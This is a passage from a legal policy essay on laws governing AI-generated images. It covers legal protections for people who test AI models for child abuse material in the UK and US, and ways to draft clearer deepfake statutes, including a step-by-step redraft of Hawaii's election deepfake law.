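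This result is strange as a way to protect children, because a man who keeps such images at home for years may have a constitutional defence to possessing them, while a safety tester who deletes one within a minute has no such defence to producing it. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argues that the case shows why the Supreme Court should clarify the law for generative AI. If the Court narrowed the right to private possession, testers would be no worse off, because that right never covered what they do.

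Britain has no equivalent right, a contrast that *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) emphasises. Britain has instead decided who may break the rules and on what terms.

### Promises from companies and the copyright request

The earlier debate about protecting AI researchers concerned AI companies more than prosecutors. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A safe harbour protects people who meet stated conditions from liability. The paper argued that companies' terms of use forbade much of the probing that safety research needs, and that researchers feared being sued or losing their accounts. It asked companies to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

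The same year, the US Copyright Office considered a request to exempt AI research from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported an exemption. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024 on the Office's advice, because the main obstacles to the research were the companies' own controls over accounts and access, not the ban on breaking locks. The government reviews these exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

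In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a shared system for reporting flaws in AI models, again with safe harbours for the people who report them. These efforts could help people who test chatbots for bias or false medical advice, because the risk they face is a lawsuit or a closed account. They could do little for child-safety testers, because a company's promise not to sue cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges.

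### Protection from prosecution

The United Kingdom has gone furthest towards an exemption in criminal law. According to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the government's AI Security Institute, a general ban on creating the material had left companies with indirect and imperfect tests. The IWF (2025) said that people testing a tool could commit an offence by inadvertently producing an illegal image.

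The 2026 Act lets the Home Secretary or another minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence for activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether a technology can create prohibited material. The defence can apply to a list of offences that includes making indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or sharing fake intimate images of adults. The list omits the new offence of making nudification tools, which has its own defence of taking reasonable steps, but ministers can change the list.

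These sections came into force on 29 June 2026, but they only give ministers the power to make regulations. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations (the affirmative procedure). Ministers appear to have made none by early December. A British company that tested directly today would therefore have no more protection than it had before the Act.

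When the regulations arrive, authorisation will remove most of the uncertainty for those who have it, because they can point to a written permission, but it won't help anyone else. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and AISI expects the government to authorise "a small number of organisations". A lone academic may find it hard to qualify. Ministers may also charge fees, attach conditions and make it a crime to breach them, so testers will have to interpret those conditions too. There is good reason to be strict, since an open exemption would attract offenders claiming to be researchers.

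American remedies are less developed. Mithani reports that Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their laws on possessing such material. But a state cannot exempt anyone from federal law, so an Arkansas company that relied on the exemption could still face the five-year federal minimum.

In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Until then, people who looked for security holes to report them had risked prosecution. Pfefferkorn suggests that the department could issue a similar public "comfort letter" for child-safety testing, or that the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one, as President Trump did with President Biden's orders on AI. The department could also make private agreements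 with individual companies, but she doubts that these would work on a large scale.

Her preferred remedy is a short federal statute. In the model used earlier for speakers, a comfort letter lowers only the chance of enforcement, because direct testing stays illegal. A statute makes the testing lawful for those it covers and stays in force until Congress repeals it. When the penalty is years in prison, even a small remaining chance of enforcement can stop a cautious company, so the statute should have a much larger effect.

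| Measure | Whom it would protect | Against what | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK testing defence | Organisations that ministers authorise | Listed UK offences | Power in force; no regulations apparent |
| Arkansas exemption | Adversarial testers | State charges over possession | In state law; federal law still applies |
| Justice Department policy of 2022 | Good-faith security researchers | Federal hacking charges | Adopted; does not cover illegal images |
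| Comfort letter or executive order | Whoever it names | Federal charges, until withdrawn | Suggested by Pfefferkorn |
| Federal safe-harbour statute | Perhaps company staff and contractors | Federal charges | Suggested by Pfefferkorn |

Pfefferkorn would consider limiting a safe harbour to a company's employees and contractors to keep offenders from abusing it. Eligibility would be easy to check, but the limit would exclude university scientists and journalists unless a company hired them, and companies might not hire their harshest critics. Kale and colleagues propose access for "vetted institutions", which could include universities. Either version would have to overcome an objection Pfefferkorn has heard in Congress, that a safe harbour rewards large technology companies that deserve punishment. She points to the REPORT Act of 2024 as a model, a short law that extended how long companies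 must preserve their reports of abuse material and passed the Senate by unanimous consent.

### Auditing a model without producing images

Researchers have also looked for ways to test models without generating illegal images. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, describes a method that scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed with Thorn for websites that host modified versions of open image models. It measures how the modifications have changed a model's internal calculations, and it stops before the model makes a picture. In tests on variants of three types of model, it identified every variant adapted to make illegal images of children.

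The method never creates an image, so a ban on producing a "visual depiction" does not apply to it. A hosting site can therefore check thousands of uploads without an exemption, a comfort letter or a decision about what counts as a proxy. Legal constraints seem to have prompted the invention. Vinith Suriyakumar, the paper's lead author, said that the law ruled out the usual means of evaluation and that his team "had to throw out the entire toolkit".

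The method is narrower than red-teaming. It detects that someone has specialised a model for abuse, but it does not show whether a determined user could get past the safeguards of an ordinary commercial tool. Developers still have only proxies for testing this.

The method could also breach a different ban in Britain. To check their results, the researchers needed modified models that they already knew could produce illegal images. The 2026 Act will make it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess a program "made or adapted for use for creating" such images, though this provision was not in force by late August. Once it is, a scientist in London repeating the work would need a ministerial authorisation, under regulations that do not yet seem to exist, or have to prove in court that she held the program for the "prevention, detection or investigation of crime".

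## Ways to draft a clearer definition

A ministerial authorisation clarifies the law only for the tester who receives it. Everyone else who edits, jokes or reports has to rely on the wording of a statute, and American legislatures have not agreed on common wording. In testimony to Vermont legislators for the National Conference of State Legislatures, Kuckuk (2025) listed five terms that state election laws use for much the same thing: synthetic media, materially deceptive media, doctored media, fabricated media and deepfake. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counts Maryland as the 30th state to pass a law on such media in elections.

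States that want matching statutes often turn to the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts them. Its *Study Committees* lists a committee on name, image and likeness but none on deepfakes. The four acts the commission approved in July 2026 concern trusts, Native American child welfare, occupational licences and gifts to minors, according to Stradley Ronon's *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting* (2026). The closest uniform text is the commission's act on intimate images, which dates from 2018, according to Centralia Law's *Intimate Images Disclosure Protected by Washington Laws*. Washington State adopted that act in 2023 and added fabricated images a year later. For election laws, drafters can borrow from advocacy groups. A Vermont bill passed in February 2026 covers "deceptive and fraudulent" synthetic media, according to BillTrack50's *An act relating to the use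 of synthetic media in elections* (2025). Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* uses nearly the same phrase.

### Naming the technology or the harm

An editor made the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi look drunk in a widely shared video by slowing the footage and adjusting it to hide the change. A news article quoted in *Election Integrity and the First Amendment* called the methods "simple, crude manipulations". California Assemblyman Marc Berman cited the video when he proposed a ban on manipulated media of candidates. A law limited to AI would not have covered the video, but his bill covered crude edits as well as deepfakes.

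The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills mainly for conservative state legislators, names no technology in the definition in its *Stop Non-Consensual Distribution of Intimate Deepfake Media Act*. The definition covers visual media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable observer" to be an authentic record of someone. An editor doesn't have to ask whether her software counts as AI, but she does have to predict what a reasonable observer would think. Because the definition covers only visual media, it doesn't protect people whose voices have been cloned.

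Public Citizen's model law names "generative adversarial network techniques", a method that trains two neural networks against each other. Most newer image generators work differently, so the phrase is already dated. The model law also covers "other digital technology", which lets it cover newer methods but makes the named technique redundant. Judge Park counted the phrase "digital technology" against Hawaii's law.

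A drafter can avoid both problems by describing the false message. The model bill in The States Project's *Ensure Voters Get Accurate Information* prohibits knowingly spreading false information about the time, place or manner of an election. *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, also proposes banning certain fakes in the 60 days before a vote. These are digital media that falsely show faulty voting equipment, blocked polling places or election workers stopping people from voting. The ban would apply only to distributors who know the media are fake and intend to keep people from voting.

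A speaker can check a video against that list without predicting anything, though "impediments" to using a polling place is a vague term. A fake picture of a burning polling station clearly shows an impediment, but a fake picture of a three-hour queue may not. The list does not protect a candidate from a fake picture of her taking a bribe, because that picture concerns her character rather than the act of voting.

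The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, argues in *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies* that fraud and defamation law would cover many of the remaining cases. Goldberg (2025) disagrees in *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, concluding from a study of committee hearings that older laws on voter suppression, civil rights and fraudulent fundraising were written for quite different conduct. The hearings also showed that legislators wanted the new laws partly to protect their own reputations. That weakens the case for a special rule, since politicians can already sue for defamation, though such suits are slow.

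*Destined to Deceive*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, proposed a standard of foreseeable harm before any court had ruled on these laws. Like the standards that later failed in California and Hawaii, the proposal has the weakness of requiring speakers to predict how an audience will react.

### Exact lists and the case for flexible words

A precise list can settle much of what a law covers. The Washington State Legislature's *Uniform Civil Remedies for Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Images Act* (2024) covers fakes of sexual activity and fakes that show the "genitals, pubic area, anus, or postpubescent female nipple", either bare or through clothing that is "less than opaque". It does not cover the shirtless politician or the swimmer in a Speedo, the examples that caused such trouble in Minnesota.

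Two other definitions settle questions that Minnesota's law left open. Washington treats a person as identifiable only if someone else could recognise her, so the law does not cover a surgeon's cropped picture that only the patient would recognise. Consent to disclosure requires a signed, plain-language agreement that includes a general description of the image, so a swimwear brand knows what document it needs from the runner in its advertisement.

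These limits leave some victims unprotected. The act doesn't cover bikini fakes, and Minnesota's shorter list wouldn't have either. A woman also has no claim if she finds fake nudes of herself on a friend's computer and he has neither shown them to anyone nor threatened to. ALEC's list is even narrower. It covers only "sexual conduct", such as intercourse and masturbation, so it excludes a fake nude of a woman standing still, which is what a nudification tool typically makes.

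Definitions that list what they cover also become outdated. Doubt arose over whether the 2022 federal law on intimate images covers fakes because its original text did not mention digitally altered pictures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*. Image generators reached the general public that year. The Senate has since passed the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which would give victims of "intimate digital forgeries" a remedy. Until such a bill becomes law, it remains doubtful whether people harmed by the new technology have a claim under the 2022 law.

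An exact list of body parts also makes a statute easier to evade. A company that wants to sell humiliating pictures can set its filter to block only the listed parts and still generate pictures of people in bikinis. If the statute instead said "intimate", a jury could decide that a bikini picture made to degrade a colleague qualifies, even though no legislator had foreseen it. Both the US Supreme Court, in *Grayned*, and the European Court of Human Rights accept that some legal words get their meaning from practice.

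The argument for a flexible word like "intimate" is strongest when nobody near the legal line is doing anything valuable. A man who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph has no lawful project for an unclear word to deter. But the same word also governs surgeons and online swimwear shops, who can't know in advance how a jury would apply it. A legislature could give companies that are liable without fault an exact list of what is covered, and keep "intimate" for people who make a picture in order to harass someone. The intent requirement would protect surgeons.

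A 2026 measure from the Utah Legislature takes a different approach, barring services from distributing "counterfeit intimate images" unless they obtain and verify the consent of the person shown. A service with verified consent has less reason to worry about which pictures meet the definition. But it is unclear what counts as verifying consent, since anyone could type a signature into a web form.

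### How much alteration

Panditharatne and colleagues would require labels only on generated or "substantially modified" material that leaves a reasonable viewer with a "significantly different understanding" of events. They argue that if nearly every political message carries a disclaimer, readers learn nothing from it. They concede that this threshold "might leave out some harmful content". They also want the same rule to cover AI and ordinary editing software.

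Public Citizen's test, like the one in California's AB 2355, is whether altered content gives viewers a "fundamentally different understanding". Suppose an editor lengthens a candidate's pause before she answers a question about her taxes, so that she seems to be hiding something. Most viewers would think significantly worse of her, but it is unclear whether their understanding would be fundamentally different.

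Congress is considering a third version in the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), which would give people control over "digital replicas" of their voice and appearance. As introduced in May, the bill covers a genuine recording if someone has "materially altered" the "fundamental character" of the performance. The Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the bill on 18 June, according to the law firm CMS, and replaced its text with an amended version.

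The May text also lists activities that do not create a replica, such as remixing and mastering, when the copyright holder has authorised the recording. Sound engineers can rely on that list much as photographers can on the European Commission's list of routine edits. Such lists protect only the trades that their drafters thought of. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supports the bill, but its *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026) warns that the bill's definition of a replica would have unintended consequences for game developers.

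### Knowledge and actual harm

In *AI Election Deepfakes*, a presentation for Public Citizen, Beller (2025) told Vermont legislators that people who unknowingly repost a deepfake are not liable. But the group's model law covers anyone who "knows or should have known" that an item is a deceptive deepfake, and a court could find that a careless reposter should have known. ALEC's "has reason to know" standard has the same weakness.

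Washington requires knowledge or reckless disregard, so carelessness is not enough for liability. FIRE objects even to recklessness, because under Minnesota's election law a person could go to jail without knowing that a clip was fake. But if only actual knowledge counts, a campaign manager can avoid liability by telling his staff not to check. The NO FAKES Act requires actual knowledge or wilful avoidance of it, which protects honest reposters better than a recklessness standard does and still makes the manager liable.

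How well a knowledge requirement protects speakers depends as much on what they must know as on how certain they must be. Under the NO FAKES Act, an individual is liable only if she knows that the person shown did not authorise the replica. A satirist knows that the politician she is mocking has not agreed, so the requirement does not protect her and she has to rely on the exemptions.

Requiring actual harm protects speakers whose fakes fool nobody. Washington requires plaintiffs to have suffered harm, but counts emotional distress alone as harm. That broad definition suits intimate images, where distress is usually the main injury, but it would work badly for political satire, because mockery may well distress a politician. A drafter could limit harm to lost votes, but a candidate could rarely prove how many votes she lost because of a clip, and certainly not before election day.

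### Named exemptions

The NO FAKES Act exempts replicas in "bona fide" news, in documentaries that do not pretend to be authentic recordings, and in "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody" that is "consistent with the public interest". These categories settle many cases, but their qualifiers are open to dispute. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that lawful speech outside the categories has no exemption, and that a person who resents a clip can always argue that it was made in bad faith or serves no public interest.

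Cato reports that Senator Peter Welch told the Judiciary Committee that the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Becca Balint, a Vermont congresswoman, because the advertisement "was not satire". It may not have been satire, but an attack advertisement is still political speech.

ALEC's definition has an open-ended exemption for "any constitutionally protected speech", and Washington exempts fabricated images that the state or federal constitution protects. Such a clause narrows an overbroad law on paper but doesn't make it clearer, because a cartoonist deciding whether to publish still has to predict how a court would apply the First Amendment.

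News exemptions usually depend on the type of outlet. Alabama's, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, covers a periodical that "routinely carries news and commentary of general interest", if the periodical makes clear that there are doubts about the material. A newspaper qualifies easily, but someone who writes a monthly newsletter on one town's planning disputes may not. Public Citizen's model uses similar wording but also has a drafting error. Its ban covers a "deceptive and fraudulent deepfake", but several of its exemptions refer to "materially deceptive audio or visual media", a phrase it never defines.

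These lists seldom include researchers. The NO FAKES Act's exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions is meant to let the study of replicas continue, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn. The May text exempts an accredited nonprofit educational institution if it acts without "direct or indirect commercial advantage". A university lab with a corporate sponsor would have to work out what "indirect" means, and an independent nonprofit without accreditation would need to show that its work is "bona fide" scholarship. Washington's act exempts medical education and treatment but not research in general, so a lab there building a detector for fake nudes would do best to get the signed agreements the act describes.

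The bill also regulates tools "primarily designed" to make replicas of specifically identified people without permission. FIRE calls this standard vague and worries about small developers whose models sometimes produce a face resembling a real person's. The phrase "specifically identified" partly addresses that objection, because a general image generator is not designed around any one person. In *Tell Congress* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues more broadly that the bill targets speech and tools when the real injury is to privacy, and that its new remedies against bad-faith removal requests are too weak to deter anyone.

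### Labels as a safe harbour

Most state election laws permit a deepfake that carries a clear disclosure, according to Reason Foundation's *Deepfakes, AI, and existing laws*. Drafters can protect speakers with the most certainty by prescribing the exact wording of the disclosure, provided that the wording is true. Public Citizen's model law prescribes "This _____ has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." But the law also covers pictures that people alter by hand, so someone who pasted a candidate into a photograph without AI would have to publish a statement that seems to attribute the change to AI. Panditharatne and colleagues suggest "This image has been manipulated", which avoids this problem.

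They would also impose the duty mainly on candidates, parties, political committees and the people they pay. An unpaid satirist could then tell from the statute's first line that it doesn't apply to them. But a fake by an unpaid enthusiast can also reach millions of viewers without a label.

Some labels are lost when content is shared. Alabama forbids a distributor to remove one "intentionally", which would cover a person who cuts the word "parody" out of a video, but not one whose phone crops it out without their noticing.

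FIRE argues that compulsory labels can mislead viewers, for example by making them distrust an honest advertisement that includes an AI-generated cornfield. Experiments on headlines labelled as AI-generated support that concern.

Disclaimers make sense only where the harm is deception. ALEC's act allows anyone to publish a fake sexual video of a real woman if it carries a clear disclaimer that it is not a record of a real event. Washington's act does not accept a disclaimer as a defence. Washington's rule is better, because a disclaimer does little to reduce the woman's humiliation.

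### Agencies and permits

A legislature can leave the details to experts. The *Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act* (Congress Docket, 2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, set up task forces on identifying AI-generated content. It would also require a disclosure on audio and visual content that generative AI has "created or substantially modified". Engineers can revise a standard faster than Congress can amend a law. But a standard for embedding a mark does not settle which edits are substantial, so the task forces could finish their work and a photographer still wouldn't know which edits require a disclosure. The bill has not advanced since it was introduced in April.

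The European Commission's guidelines answered that question for routine edits, but such guidance would help speakers less in states where rival candidates can sue.

Authorisation, as in Britain's planned defence for AI testers, gives its holders the most certainty. It suits a small number of organisations doing dangerous work, but it would be intolerable for satire because comedians would need government permission to mock officials.

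### The record in court

American judges have ruled on some of these choices directly and on others only in different kinds of law.

| Choice | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on false voting information | Judge Mendez suggested it as a narrower alternative; the Eighth Circuit found that challengers to Minnesota's version had standing |
| Likely harm to a candidate | Failed in California and Hawaii |
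| Exact list of body parts | Apparently no constitutional ruling on the lists in Washington's act or the Take It Down Act |
| Alteration threshold | California's AB 2839 excluded "minor modifications" and failed on other grounds |
| Knowledge requirement | Helped federal laws survive in *Williams* and *Humanitarian Law Project*; did not save the Communications Decency Act |
| Actual harm | Mendez and Park both counted its absence against the state; apparently untested in an election deepfake law |
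| Named exemptions | An exception for works of serious value did not save the animal cruelty law in *Stevens* |
| Labels | Size rules failed in California and Hawaii; a judge blocked Montana's disclaimer law for one committee |
| Agency guidance | The chance to ask officials helped the village in *Hoffman Estates*; a change of policy without fair notice cost the FCC its case in *Fox* |
| Authorised testers | Apparently no ruling; Britain has yet to make the regulations |

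### One clause in four steps

Hawaii's Act 191 is a good clause to repair, because Judge Park explained in detail what was wrong with it. Calvert reads her ruling as a lesson in narrow tailoring and in leaving room for satire. In condensed form, the clause said:

> Nobody may distribute materially deceptive media in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people vote.

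The first step replaces the forecast with a description of what the recording must show, and drops any mention of technology.

> **Step 1.** Nobody may distribute an image, video or sound recording that would lead a reasonable viewer or listener to believe that a candidate said or did something the candidate did not say or do.

Dawn O'Brien no longer has to guess whether her picture of Trump endorsing Governor Green would lose him votes, but she still has to guess whether people would believe it. The clause is clearer but broader, because removing the risk element also removed the only mental state requirement. It now covers, for example, a grandmother who shares a fake in good faith.

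The second step adds a threshold for alteration.

The second step is to add: "This section applies only if the recording misstates the substance of what the candidate said or the main events in which the candidate took part. It does not apply to accurate translation, or to changes to light, colour, sharpness or length, unless they cause such a misstatement."

This wording excludes the lip-synced translation, because the candidate did say the substance of it. It covers the clip of JD Vance that stopped before he finished his point, even though every word in it was his. But "substance" and "main" introduce new ambiguity. For example, a court could rule either way if an editor added a smirk to a candidate's face in footage of a memorial service she really attended.

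The third step deals with the speaker's state of mind, and borrows the idea of wilful avoidance from the NO FAKES Act.

The third step is to add a requirement of knowledge and intent: "A person breaks this rule only if they know, or have deliberately avoided finding out, that the recording is false in this way, and intend viewers or listeners to believe it."

Unlike Minnesota's requirement of an intent to influence an election, a requirement of an intent to be believed excludes most parodists, who usually want the audience to see the joke. It also excludes the grandmother. But it covers political scientists who show volunteers a fake candidate video, because they need the volunteers to believe it for an hour. The last step therefore has to exempt these researchers explicitly.

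> **Step 4.** The drafter then adds, "This section does not apply to (a) a report that tells its audience the recording is false or disputed; (b) a study whose participants have agreed to take part and learn, before the session ends, which recordings were false; or (c) a recording with a notice, in or directly beside it, that an ordinary viewer would see. Only the candidate shown may sue, and only for harm the recording has caused."

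The news exemption covers a kind of report regardless of the outlet, so it protects a one-person newsletter and avoids the favouritism that Mendez found in California's law. Including the notice is one way to avoid liability, and a satirist who dislikes labels can rely on step 3 instead.

The table applies each version to the six everyday items and the three research projects. It assumes that a political committee uses each of the six items in an advertisement without the candidate's consent and means to deceive only with the hand-made composite. It also assumes that the sharpening software turned a menu into an envelope.

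| Case | Act 191 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-exposure phone photo | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI-sharpened news photo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hand-made composite | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it did harm |
| Labelled AI parody | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No | No |
| Lip-synced translation | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No |
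| Documentary reconstruction | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not | No | No |
| Face-swap dataset without candidates | No | No | No | No | No |
| Fake candidate video in an experiment | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing for illegal sexual images of children | No | No | No | No | No |

The dataset and the safety test come out the same in every column because their legal risks lie in other statutes.

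Hoaxes remain a doubtful case. A deadpan satirist may want viewers to believe a clip for ten seconds and then laugh at themselves. The drafter could require that the maker intend viewers to still believe the clip after watching all of it, but a dishonest campaign could then admit that the clip is fake only in the final second, knowing that most people scroll on before the end.

The redraft would still face strict scrutiny because it regulates speech about candidates. Its narrow reach would help it survive, but requiring actual harm weakens the state's best justification, since a suit for damages cannot stop a convincing fake on the last weekend before a vote. Letting the candidate ask for a court order before polling day would solve that problem, but a judge would then have to decide within hours whether a recording is false and whether its maker meant people to believe it. American courts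 are also especially reluctant to stop speech before a full trial.
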